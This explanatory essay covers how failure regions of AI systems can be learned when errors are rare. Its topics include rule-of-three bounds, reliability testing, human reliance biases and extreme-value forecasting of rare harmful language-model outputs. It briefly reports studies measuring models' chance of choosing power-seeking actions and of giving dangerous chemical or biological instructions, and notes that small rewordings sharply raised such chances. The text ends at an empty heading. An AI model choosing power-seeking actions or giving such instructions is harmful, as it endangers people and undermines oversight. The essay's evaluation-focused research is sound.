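# Learning where an AI system fails when its errors are rare or cannot be observed

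## What a failure region is and how one could be learned

A failure region of an AI system is a describable set of cases on which the system's error rate is well above its average. A program that reads X-rays might do well on adults and badly on infants, and a translation system might translate news articles well and recipes badly. Someone who knows the system's failure regions can check its work there and leave the rest unchecked. Finding these regions is hard when the system rarely errs, when the right answer becomes known late or never, or when wrong answers look like right ones.

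Software testers used the idea of a failure region before machine learning researchers did. Inputs that make a faulty program fail tend to cluster. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a program's failure rate, the share of all possible inputs that cause a failure, from its failure pattern, which is where those inputs lie. A tester who knows only the rate can say how often to expect failures but not which inputs will cause them. Failures can fill a block or a strip of the input range or sit at isolated points, and testers encounter blocks and strips more often.

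Machine learning researchers usually call a failure region an "error slice". *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a group of cases on which the system's average loss (a numerical penalty for mistakes) exceeds its average loss over all cases by more than a chosen margin. The group should also be as coherent as possible, so that people can interpret it.

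A failure region has to be coherent to be useful as a warning. The set of all cases that a system gets wrong has an error rate of 100%, but nobody can tell whether a new case belongs to it without already having the right answer. A usable description has to rest on features that people can see beforehand. It also has to pick out something real, and Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) point out in *CB-SLICE* that some of the groups found by automatic search are only noise. A system may even have no useful failure region. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) argue in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* that if a system's errors fall into a great many small types, those types are probably too numerous for anyone to remember and too specific to be of much use.

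### A system that is 99.2% accurate

Suppose a system reads contracts and answers whether the client may end each one early. Two percent of the contracts have a later amendment that changes the termination clause. The system is wrong on 30% of these because it sometimes answers from the original clause. It is wrong on 0.2% of all other contracts.

Out of 10,000 contracts, 200 have such an amendment, and the system gets 60 of them wrong. It also gets about 20 of the other 9,800 wrong, for a total of about 80 errors. Its error base rate (the share of all cases it gets wrong) is therefore about 0.8%, and its accuracy is about 99.2%. About 75% of the errors are in the 2% of contracts that have such an amendment. A user who handles 50 contracts a month sees one amended contract a month, an error in the region about every three months, and an error elsewhere about every ten months.

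A different system could be wrong on 0.8% of every kind of contract. It would have the same accuracy but no failure region, so a buyer could not distinguish the two systems by accuracy alone. In research on people working with AI, a system's error boundary is the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) identifies two properties of that boundary as important for the people who have to learn it: parsimony, or how simple it is to describe, and stochasticity, or how far errors inside it are a matter of chance. The first contract system's boundary is simple, since one feature describes it, but also quite stochastic, since the system gets seven in ten amended contracts right.

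Stringham and colleagues judge whether a region is worth warning about by its coverage, the share of all errors that fall inside it, and its error ratio, the number of wrong outputs in it divided by the number of right ones. The amended contracts have a coverage of 75% and an error ratio of 60 to 140, or 0.43. That is slightly below the cut-off of 0.5 that Stringham and colleagues use in their own analysis, but they add that the right cut-off depends on the stakes and may be lower for very accurate systems. A lower cut-off seems right here, because the system errs on amended contracts 150 times as often as on other contracts.

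The sensible response is local distrust, which means relying less on the system for one kind of case while continuing to rely on it elsewhere. The idea has a precedent in work on older kinds of automation. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude that guides reliance, which is a behaviour. Two of the properties they think trust should have bear on the contracts. Trust should be calibrated, meaning that it matches what the automation can do, and functionally specific, meaning that it differs between the automation's functions and modes. Local distrust extends that specificity to kinds of case.

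A user can be calibrated on average and still misjudge particular kinds of cases. Someone who is 99.2% confident in every answer is perfectly calibrated over the year, but slightly too cautious about ordinary contracts and 29 percentage points too confident about amended ones. That user may also get excellent results. But *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) counts reliance as appropriate only when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference, so accepting everything an accurate system recommends does not qualify. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) draws a similar distinction mathematically, separating the loss from relying too much or too little from the loss from failing to tell cases apart.

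### Spotting an error and predicting where errors occur

"Telling cases apart" covers two tasks that are easy to confuse. Spotting an error means looking at one output and judging that it is wrong. Predicting where errors occur means looking at a case, before there is any output, and judging that the system is likely to fail on it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) gives a bare formal version of prediction: a mental model of the system is a function that takes an input and returns "trust" or "do not trust". The system's output does not appear in it. (The all-or-nothing answer is a simplification. For the contracts, a good model would return something like 70% and 99.8%.)

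A person can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other. Suppose a senior lawyer can recognise a wrong answer by reading the contract but has never noticed that the wrong answers cluster, and so has to read all 50 contracts a month. A paralegal who knows that the system tends to fail on amended contracts, but cannot tell which answers about them are wrong, can still send one contract a month to somebody who can. Stringham and colleagues measure prediction separately for a related reason. A person may correctly predict that the system will fail but be unable to answer the question unaided, and then the combined accuracy of person and system will not measure what the person has learned.

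For spotting, psychologists have a standard tool. Signal detection theory deals with yes-or-no judgments on uncertain evidence, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose it for people who oversee AI. It splits performance into sensitivity, which is how well an observer can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and the criterion, which is how much evidence the observer demands before calling an output wrong. Three reviewers of the 10,000 contracts might produce these results:

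| Reviewer | Hits (wrong answers flagged) | Misses (wrong answers passed) | False alarms (right answers flagged) | Right answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 78 | 2 | 4,960 | 4,960 |
| Middling | 67 | 13 | 1,587 | 8,333 |
| Trusting | 40 | 40 | 226 | 9,694 |

The suspicious reviewer catches nearly twice as many errors as the trusting one, but all three reviewers have the same sensitivity. The usual measure of sensitivity, d′, is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, after converting each to standard deviations on a normal curve. It is about 2 for each reviewer. They differ only in where they set the criterion. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives the example of two people in a face-recognition test who have the same rates as the suspicious and middling reviewers. One scores 74% correct and the other 84%, although their memories are equally good. For the same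 reason, a test that contains only wrong outputs cannot measure sensitivity, since a reviewer could get a perfect score by flagging everything.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula for where a reviewer should set the criterion for flagging an output. It describes over-reliance and reflexive suspicion as criteria misplaced in opposite directions. Under the formula, a reviewer should divide the probability of the evidence if the output is wrong by its probability if the output is right, and flag the output once this ratio reaches a threshold. The threshold is the odds that an output is right, multiplied by the stakes in judging a right output correctly and divided by the stakes in judging a wrong one correctly.

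Predicting where errors are likely helps a reviewer spot them. Suppose a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. A reviewer who knows only the overall accuracy faces odds of about 125 to 1 that any given answer is right, and should flag almost nothing. With a d′ of 2, this reviewer catches about 6 of the 80 errors and raises 3 false alarms. A reviewer who is no more perceptive but knows about the amendments should use odds of 2.3 to 1 for amended contracts and 499 to 1 for the rest. This reviewer catches about 43 errors and raises 11 false alarms. If a miss is much worse than a false alarm, both reviewers should flag more, but the one who knows the region keeps the advantage. These figures assume that reviewers place the criterion perfectly; real reviewers also tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

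### Four ways in which evidence can be lacking

A user could learn about the amendments from somebody who has searched for the system's weak spots. Otherwise the user has to learn from cases, which requires ground truth, the correct answer established independently of the system and of the person judging it. For the contracts, this might be a ruling from outside counsel who has the whole file. The user has to receive the ground truth as outcome feedback, which is information, after a decision, about whether the system was right in that case. Then the user has to notice that the wrong cases share a feature, check how often the system was right in cases with that feature, and recognise the feature in the next contract before relying on the answer.

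This is slow even with complete and immediate feedback. In a year the user handles 600 contracts, 12 of them amended, and can expect three or four errors among the 12 and about one among the other 588. The few contracts with errors will have other things in common too, perhaps a client or a poor scan, and any of these could look like the cause. A clean record doesn't prove much either, since there is about a one in three chance that the first three amended contracts will all be free of errors.

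Real feedback is often worse, and it can fall short in four ways. Errors may be rare. The truth may come late. People may learn the truth only for some decisions. Or errors may be undetectable, which means that a given observer, with the time and tools at hand, cannot tell them from correct outputs. Each of these can happen without the others:

- *Errors are rare.* A supermarket till identifies fruit by camera. The cashier is holding the fruit, so every mistake is plain at once, but the till gets only one item in several thousand wrong.
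- *Truth is late.* A system that calculates pensions gets one in five wrong. A clerk who redoes the sum can see the mistake today. The payments that would otherwise expose it begin in thirty years.
- *Truth is seen only for some decisions.* A spam filter errs often. Its owner notices at a glance when junk reaches the inbox but never opens the folder of blocked mail, where a wrongly blocked letter would be just as easy to recognise. This is selective feedback: the decision itself determines what anyone observes.
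- *Errors are undetectable.* A navigation system often misjudges how long a drive will take. No driver can tell a bad estimate from a good one by looking at it, though every trip supplies the answer within a few hours.

What fixes one shortage may not help with another. The cashier needs more cases. The owner of the spam filter needs to check a random sample of the blocked mail, because reading more of the inbox would reveal nothing about the messages that the filter wrongly blocks. The driver needs only to keep a record of past trips.

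The contract system could have all four shortages at once. Amended contracts come up once a month. A client may not try to leave a contract for years, and a client who is told they can't leave may never try. The reviewer's file may also be missing the amendment, in which case the wrong answer would match everything in the file.

### When the system is better than people on average

A system is superhuman on average if it is more accurate than the best people across all cases combined, even if it is less accurate on some kinds of case. Suppose the best lawyers are right about 95% of contracts, whether or not the contracts have been amended. The system, which is right about 99.2% of all contracts, would then be superhuman on average but much less accurate than the lawyers on amended contracts.

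A user who cannot tell the cases apart does best to defer. In the model of advice-taking in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), greater readiness to accept the AI's advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person. A lawyer who always defers is right 99.2% of the time, and one who always overrules the system is right 95% of the time. But a lawyer who defers except on amended contracts is right 99.7% of the time, which removes more than 60% of the remaining errors. A higher average accuracy therefore strengthens the case for habitual deference, even though that habit leads to errors in the failure region.

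The lawyer's own doubts also become much less useful as a warning. If the lawyer and the system make mistakes independently, and the question has a yes-or-no answer, the system is wrong in only about 13% of their disagreements overall. The figure is 89% for amended contracts and 4% for the others, so a lawyer who knows about the amendments can tell which disagreements to take seriously. Without that knowledge, a lawyer who ever learns the correct answers will find that disagreeing with the system was usually a mistake, and may reasonably stop doing it.

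A superhuman system also makes ground truth harder to get. On ordinary contracts, a lawyer who is right 95% of the time will mark about 26 of the system's right answers as wrong for every real error they find. And on some kinds of cases where the system is weak, people may be no better. If the lawyers had been right on only 65% of amended contracts, they could still have used the failure region to decide when to get a second opinion or put off the decision, but replacing the system's answers with their own would have led to more errors.

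## How many cases it takes to reveal a rare failure

Suppose a user sends 300 randomly chosen contracts to outside counsel, who has the whole file for each one and agrees with the system every time. Few users get feedback this good. Counsel's rulings are correct, prompt and complete, so only the rarity of errors could still hide the failure region. The system gets an amended contract wrong in 0.6% of all cases (30% of 2%), so the chance that 300 contracts include no such error is 0.994 to the power 300, or about 16%.

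### The rule of three

A run of cases without errors can rule out high error rates, though it cannot show that a system never errs. If the error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of n cases in a row without an error is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any p for which this chance is below 5%, so the largest remaining p satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. Since ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, the 95% upper bound on the error rate after n independent cases with no errors is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three.

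In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule of three, which they credit to Hanley, whenever a complication has not happened yet. For more than 30 patients, the 95% upper limit on the complication rate is about three divided by the number of patients, so a surgeon with 60 uneventful operations still cannot rule out a rate of 5%. The same arithmetic appears in a post on OpenAI's alignment blog. OpenAI had several of its models write new replies in about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats. In a sample of that size, a misbehaviour with a true rate of about 0.003% would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

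For the 300 contracts, the upper bound is 1%. That is correct, since the true error rate is 0.8%, but it is a bound on the average. The 300 contracts include only about six amended ones. For so few cases 3/n is too rough, and the exact calculation gives an upper bound of 39% for amended contracts. To get that down to 1%, the user would need 300 amended contracts without an error, which means going through about 15,000 random contracts, or 25 years of work. (Somebody who already suspected amendments could go and collect 300 of them, which is the appeal of searching for failures deliberately.)

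The 95% means that a system with an error rate above 1% would make at least one error in at least 95% of such tests. It is not the chance that this system's error rate is below 1%, which also depends on what people knew beforehand.

### Waiting for an error

If a type of error occurs at rate p, the first one takes an average of 1/p cases to appear. For errors on amended contracts, that is 167 contracts, or a little over three months at 50 a month. Half of all users would see their first such error within 115 contracts, but one in twenty would still not have seen one after 500, which is ten months.

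The figure of 500 comes from applying the rule of three in reverse, and learning theory has a general version of this calculation. Suppose the errors in some region make up a share e of all cases. The chance that n cases include none of them is (1 − e)^n, which is at most exp(−en). So ln(1/d)/e cases are enough to see at least one of these errors with confidence 1 − d. With e = 0.006 and d = 0.05, this comes to 500 cases.

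But a user who does not know where the failure region is needs a sample that would expose it anywhere. With K candidate regions, the chance of missing at least one with an error share of e or more is at most K times the chance of missing any given one, so the number of cases needed rises to (ln K + ln(1/d))/e. For a million candidates this is about 2,800 contracts, less than six times as many as for one candidate, because the number grows only with the logarithm of K.

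Some families of regions are infinite. "Contracts longer than x pages", for example, is a different region for every x. Learning theorists measure the richness of such a family by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of cases from which the family can pick out every subset. A length cut-off can include or exclude any single contract, but it can never pick out only the shorter of two, so its VC dimension is 1. "Between x and y pages" has a VC dimension of 2, since no such range includes the shortest and longest of three contracts but not the middle one. For a family of VC dimension V, the number of cases needed is of the order of (V × ln(1/e) + ln(1/d))/e, so it grows roughly in proportion to V. If the family includes every possible set of contracts, V is infinite and no sample is large enough.

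### How much a few errors can teach

Once errors start to arrive, they can narrow down the candidates very quickly. Suppose an analyst draws up a list of K candidate regions, each containing a share m of all cases, and then finds that k errors all lie inside one of them. Could this be a coincidence? If a region has nothing to do with the errors, each error has a chance m of falling inside it anyway, and all k do so with probability m^k. The number of irrelevant regions that contain all k errors by chance is therefore K × m^k on average. With a million candidates that each cover 2% of cases, it falls as follows:

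| Errors seen | Irrelevant regions expected to contain them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 400 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.0032 |

Five errors are enough to single out the right region from a million. Eight would be enough for a trillion.

Collecting the five errors takes far longer than comparing them with the million candidates, which a computer could do almost instantly. On average, the system makes five errors on amended contracts in about 830 contracts, or 17 months, and somebody has to recognise each error. If the reviewer recognised only one in five, collecting five errors would take about seven years.

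Among other simplifications, the calculation assumes that all the errors lie in one region, whereas the contract system also errs elsewhere. Those other errors make little difference. In 1,000 contracts the user can expect six errors on amended contracts and two on others, and the expected number of irrelevant regions that contain at least six of the eight is still only about 0.002. The size of the candidate regions matters more. If each covered half of all cases, singling one out would take 25 errors.

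Overlap between regions is a more serious problem. Suppose 80% of amended contracts are more than ten years old. Then all five errors will be in old contracts about a third of the time, and it would take 14 errors to bring that chance below 5%. The system's correct answers also help here, because a reviewer who sees it do well on old contracts without amendments can rule out age as the explanation.

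The list must also include the true region, and the analyst must fix the list before looking at the errors. Someone who notices a pattern afterwards has in effect searched through all the patterns they might have noticed, so K must count those too. Finally, the way of finding errors must not favour one region. If a reviewer checks only contracts with poor scans, all the errors they find will be in those contracts, whether or not the system fails more often on them.

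### The limits of reliability testing

A computer that controls an aircraft may need a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, which implies about ten billion hours between failures. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated that a test of one such system would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce a single failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average to 114 years, but they point out that these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten.

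Reaching the target can still take far too long if testers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement, a method engineers call reliability growth modelling. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% over six successive bug fixes. On the fitted trend, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

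Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that fixing bugs improves reliability more and more slowly. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to come to light first, so the remaining ones are harder to find and removing them helps less. After 40 failures of one command-and-control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. They also mention a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

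Even a long run without failure supports only a limited prediction about future reliability. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing. Under their model, the chance that it will run for at least another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). The program therefore has a 50:50 chance of lasting another t hours, so an observer would need to see a billion hours without failure to give it even odds of lasting a billion more.

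Kalra and Paddock did similar calculations for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

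The figure of 96 comes from (1.96/0.2)² and does not depend on the error rate. Estimating the contract system's overall error rate to within 20% would also take about 96 errors, or about 12,000 contracts. Finding where a system fails can therefore take far fewer errors than measuring precisely how often it fails. The five errors that identify amended contracts as error-prone would come from about 17 amended contracts, and on that evidence the error rate among them could be anything from about 10% to 56%.

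A contract system does not need to be as reliable as an aircraft, and it can process test cases much faster than contracts arrive in practice. Butler and Finelli give the example of a system that receives one input a month in use but takes only a tenth of a second to process it in a test. Such a system could meet the one-in-a-billion standard with an expected 16 days of testing. Butler and Finelli add that testers must check whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than running the program. With contracts, this checking takes nearly all the time. If counsel needs an hour per contract, checking 15,000 would take one person more than seven years of full-time work.

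### What prior knowledge adds

One reply to these arguments is that people rarely start from complete ignorance. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that prior information is especially valuable when an event is possible but has not yet occurred in the data, partly because different ways of representing ignorance can lead to conflicting advice.

Prior information can greatly change what a lawyer should conclude from the same contracts. Suppose one lawyer has seen an earlier version of the system fail on amended contracts, and thinks it 90% likely that the new version gets 30% of them wrong. Another lawyer has no reason to suspect amendments and puts the chance at 5%. Both think that if the system doesn't have this problem, it is as good on amended contracts as on the rest. They then see it get six amended contracts right. By Bayes' theorem, the first lawyer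 should now think the problem 52% likely, and the second 0.6%.

Knowing how a system works can also shorten the list of candidate regions. An engineer who knows that the system reads each document in a file separately might suspect only 20 kinds of contract, including amended ones. With K = 20 and m = 0.02, two errors in the same region are enough, and they take less than seven months to appear on average.

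Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, recommend that engineers design systems with few interacting components and simple interactions between their failures, so that mathematical proof and reliability analysis remain feasible. Littlewood and Strigini accept that such evidence helps but doubt that it can justify the reliability that the most critical software needs. To be confident of a median of a million hours without failure after a thousand-hour test, an observer must have more or less believed in the million hours before the test. A good record with earlier products doesn't justify that belief. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will succeed next time is only 11/12. A proof also applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Littlewood, in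 *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically.

These objections matter less when the aim is to find a failure region. An engineer's hunch about amendments is a good enough reason to check 20 amended contracts, though not to certify a system. If the hunch is wrong, only the effort of checking them is wasted.

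### Forecasting failures from near misses

Developers of language models face the problem on a larger scale. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that behaviour that is almost impossible to observe in testing will occur with some regularity once the public uses a model. But developers can also learn from cases in which nothing went wrong. A language model's output is partly random, so a query that produced a harmless reply might have had a small chance of producing a harmful one, and developers can measure that chance.

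Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such near misses to forecast how bad the worst query will be among many more queries than anyone has tested. Their method has five steps:

1. For each test query, estimate the elicitation probability p, which is the chance that a reply shows the unwanted behaviour. One way is to sample many replies and count.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p). A higher p always gives a higher score.
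3. Take the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, these run from the top 1 in 100 to the top 1 in 1,000.
4. Plot the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least this high against the score, and fit a straight line through the ten points.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries after release. Convert the score at that point back into a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of the n queries.

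The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution comes to resemble one of three types. For the Gumbel type, the logarithm of the share of values above a given score decreases in a nearly straight line as the score rises.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the fitted line passes through a score of −2.6 at the top 1 in 100 (an elicitation probability of about 1.4 in a million) and −2.1 at the top 1 in 1,000 (about 0.03%). A developer who read one reply per query would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong. But the score rises by 0.5 with every tenfold increase in queries, so it reaches −1.1 at the top 1 in 100,000, where the elicitation probability is about 5%.

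Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and compared it with a simpler forecast that fits a log-normal distribution to all the test queries. They made three kinds of forecast. The table shows the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| What they forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal method |
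|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among n queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a given elicitation probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply in n queries (from 1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, which is large, though 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. The extreme-value method underestimated that probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method, and underestimates give developers false confidence. The extreme-value method also did well when no one was trying to misuse the model. Jones and colleagues gave a model many different system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) and forecast how likely it would be to choose a power-seeking or similar action in a multiple-choice question under the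 worst prompt. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method.

The forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the later ones, which may not be true if people change how they use a model or attackers adapt to it. They also assume that the ten highest scores lie far enough into the tail for the straight line to hold, and with only ten points the result is sensitive to which queries happened to be in the test. The experiments covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, but a real deployment may handle billions of queries. In most of the experiments, p was the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes little computation but leaves out every other way of wording the same instructions.

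Later work has found problems with the statistics. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* shows that fitting a line through ten points gives biased forecasts even when the tail is Gumbel-type. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) warns that estimates of a tail's shape can produce false positives, and proposes checking how well the curve fits and whether the result stays stable when the tail's cut-off changes.

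To estimate small probabilities of harmful replies, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, replace the fixed harmful text with a judge model that decides whether a reply is harmful. To avoid sampling many harmless replies, they alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful replies more often, then correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a certain harmful reply, that reply counts for a thousandth in the estimate. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. Their method requires access to the model's weights, and the judge's mistakes carry over into the estimate.

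Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the probability rose from about one in a million to 19%. A test can therefore include the right question but miss the failure because of how the question is worded. This sensitivity also makes a failure region hard to describe, since its boundary moves with small changes of wording.

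Estimating a probability of one in 100,000 may take around a million ordinary samples, according to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method concentrates the sampling on replies that seem to be heading towards the rare event. It pauses partway through a batch, continues each of those replies in several ways, and drops some of the others. Each reply carries a weight that keeps the final estimate unbiased. For still rarer events, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found in small models that some existing methods often return an estimate of zero, while another tends to overestimate. They suggest that overestimates may be preferable for a cautious safety audit.

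Repeated sampling could also extract more information from scarce ground truth. Once counsel has ruled on a contract, a program can check any number of the system's answers about it. If the system has a 30% chance of error each time it reads an amended contract, ten runs on each of the 300 contracts would almost certainly reveal the problem. But extra runs would reveal nothing new if the system always gets the same 30% of amended contracts wrong.

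OpenAI has tried forecasting more directly by having a new model write replies in past conversations with users before its release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) explains that covering possible failures requires both simulating enough conversations and having an audit sensitive enough to find the misbehaviour in them, much as the contract user has to wait for errors and then recognise them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the test covered four models and about 1.3 million conversations. In hindsight, an automated audit would have caught the one significant new kind of misbehaviour that the researchers knew of in ChatGPT over that period. The paper calls this limited evidence because the behaviour was relatively common.

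Past conversations are also a poor guide to new kinds of use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's pre-release tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access while it built new tests and added monitoring.

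## What people conclude from few errors or none

The calculations so far show what a careful statistician could conclude from a given number of cases. Users of a system depart from those conclusions in fairly regular ways. This problem is separate from the tendency to overlook rare targets in a visual search, because a person can know about every error that has occurred and still misjudge where the next one will be.

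### Acting as if rare errors were rarer

Psychologists distinguish between decisions from description, in which people are told the odds of each option, and decisions from experience, in which they try the options and see what happens. A lawyer who has read that the system gets 30% of amended contracts wrong is deciding from description, while one who has only used it for a year is deciding from experience.

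Learning about rare events from experience and from descriptions can lead to opposite mistakes. In *Small feedback-based decisions and their limited correspondence to description-based decisions*, Barron and Erev (2003) found that people who learn from experience underweight rare events, choosing as if they were less likely than they are. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) contrasted this with choices from description, where people act as if rare events were more likely than they are. They explored two possible causes of the underweighting. People may rely on small samples, which often contain no rare event, and they may give too much weight to whatever they saw last.

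Small samples mislead even people who reason well. Suppose 100 firms start using the contract system and each handles 50 contracts in the first month. The system gets an amended contract wrong in 0.6% of all cases, so about 74 of the firms will see no such error, 22 will see one, and 4 will see two or more. The average observed rate across all the firms is right. But 74 firms have observed a rate of zero and the other 26 a rate of at least 2%, more than three times the true rate, so most firms start out too confident and a minority start out too worried.

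This bias should shrink with time, since after a year only about 3% of firms would still have seen no error on an amended contract. It shrinks much less if people rely on recent cases. If a user judges the system by the last 20 contracts, there is an 89% chance that those 20 include no such error. Most of the time, that user would behave like someone who had never seen an error, even after seeing a dozen over the years.

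Researchers disagree about how much underweighting remains once sampling is accounted for. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, recount that Fox and Hadar attributed the discrepancy to sampling error, whereas Barron, Erev and Hertwig's group thought it required a different theory of choice. Some newer data suggest that sampling error is not the full explanation. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had people choose 100 times between a sure payoff of zero and a gamble that paid 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise. After every choice, people saw what both options had paid, so a typical participant saw the big loss about ten times. The gamble loses 0.1 points on average, yet people took it 71% of the time.

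A taste for gambling does not explain this, because other participants were offered the reverse gamble, which usually lost 1 point and occasionally won 10. They took it only 28% of the time, even though it was worth taking on average. Still, the better option was ahead by only a tenth of a point per choice, so choosing the worse one made little difference. A one-in-ten event is also far more common than an error by the contract system.

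The surprise of a loss apparently made people switch, whichever way they had been choosing. After a 10-point loss, people who had just taken the gamble abandoned it 33% of the time, compared with 22% after a win. People who had just avoided the gamble took it up 58% of the time after it lost, compared with 48% after it paid off. The gamble was most popular three rounds after a loss, and then people grew warier as more rounds passed, as if another loss were due. If users of the contract system react this way, their caution will rise and fall with the time since the last error, which is unrelated to whether the next contract has an amendment.

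### Limits that drivers never met

A written warning may not make up for what experience leaves out. According to Erev's *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, people are at first oversensitive to a rare outcome that someone has described to them, but once feedback is available, most behave as if they believed that "it won't happen to me".

*Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, 2015) reports a study of 15 drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed and a safe distance from the car in front. The drivers read the owner's manual, which explained what the system could and could not do, and then drove the same route ten times within two months. Their trust rose quickly and levelled off fairly high after the fifth drive, or about three and a half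 hours on the road. Limitations they had read about but not encountered tended to disappear from their understanding of the system.

The group of fifteen drivers was small, and they may simply have forgotten some limitations. This hardly matters for safety, because drivers remember the limitations they encounter on the road, which they would have discovered anyway, and forget the ones they knew only from the manual. A lawyer warned about amended contracts would see the warning confirmed about once every three months. Such infrequent confirmation is one reason some researchers, including Beggiato and colleagues, recommend periodic reminders.

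Drivers can also fail to act on a system's limit that they heard about the same day. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes test-track experiments in which people supervised a highly reliable but imperfect assisted-driving system. After 30 minutes, the car in front moved out of the lane, revealing a garbage bag or a balloon replica of a stationary car. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and, where the experiment required it, their hands on the wheel.

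According to *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up analysis of the same 76 people, the instructions gave objects in the lane as an example of something the driver would have to deal with, and 60 of the drivers had received detailed classroom training. The object was first visible 11 seconds ahead, then hidden by the car in front until about 3 seconds before impact. The automation neither braked nor gave a warning. Some of the drivers who crashed never touched the wheel, and requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference to how they responded.

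Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. Pipkorn and colleagues also compared drivers by how far they had trusted the automation to handle the object. High-trust drivers generally reacted later than low-trust drivers or not at all, and only high-trust drivers crashed. But the drivers rated their trust after the event, and those who had just hit a garbage bag might well have said they had trusted the car in order to explain the crash. The link between trust and crashing is plausible, but its size is uncertain. Trust was also not the only difference, since 70% of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour.

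All 76 drivers had the same 30 minutes of smooth driving, so the experiment cannot show how much of their confidence came from the drive and how much they already had. The drive should have added almost nothing, because a car that brakes for stationary objects and one that ignores them would behave identically for half an hour behind another vehicle on a clear track. The evidence is equally likely either way, so a perfect Bayesian reasoner would have finished the drive believing exactly what the instructors had said about objects at the start. Likewise, forty-nine correct answers about ordinary contracts may well feel like evidence, but they do not show that the system reads amendments properly.

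### People who have experienced a failure

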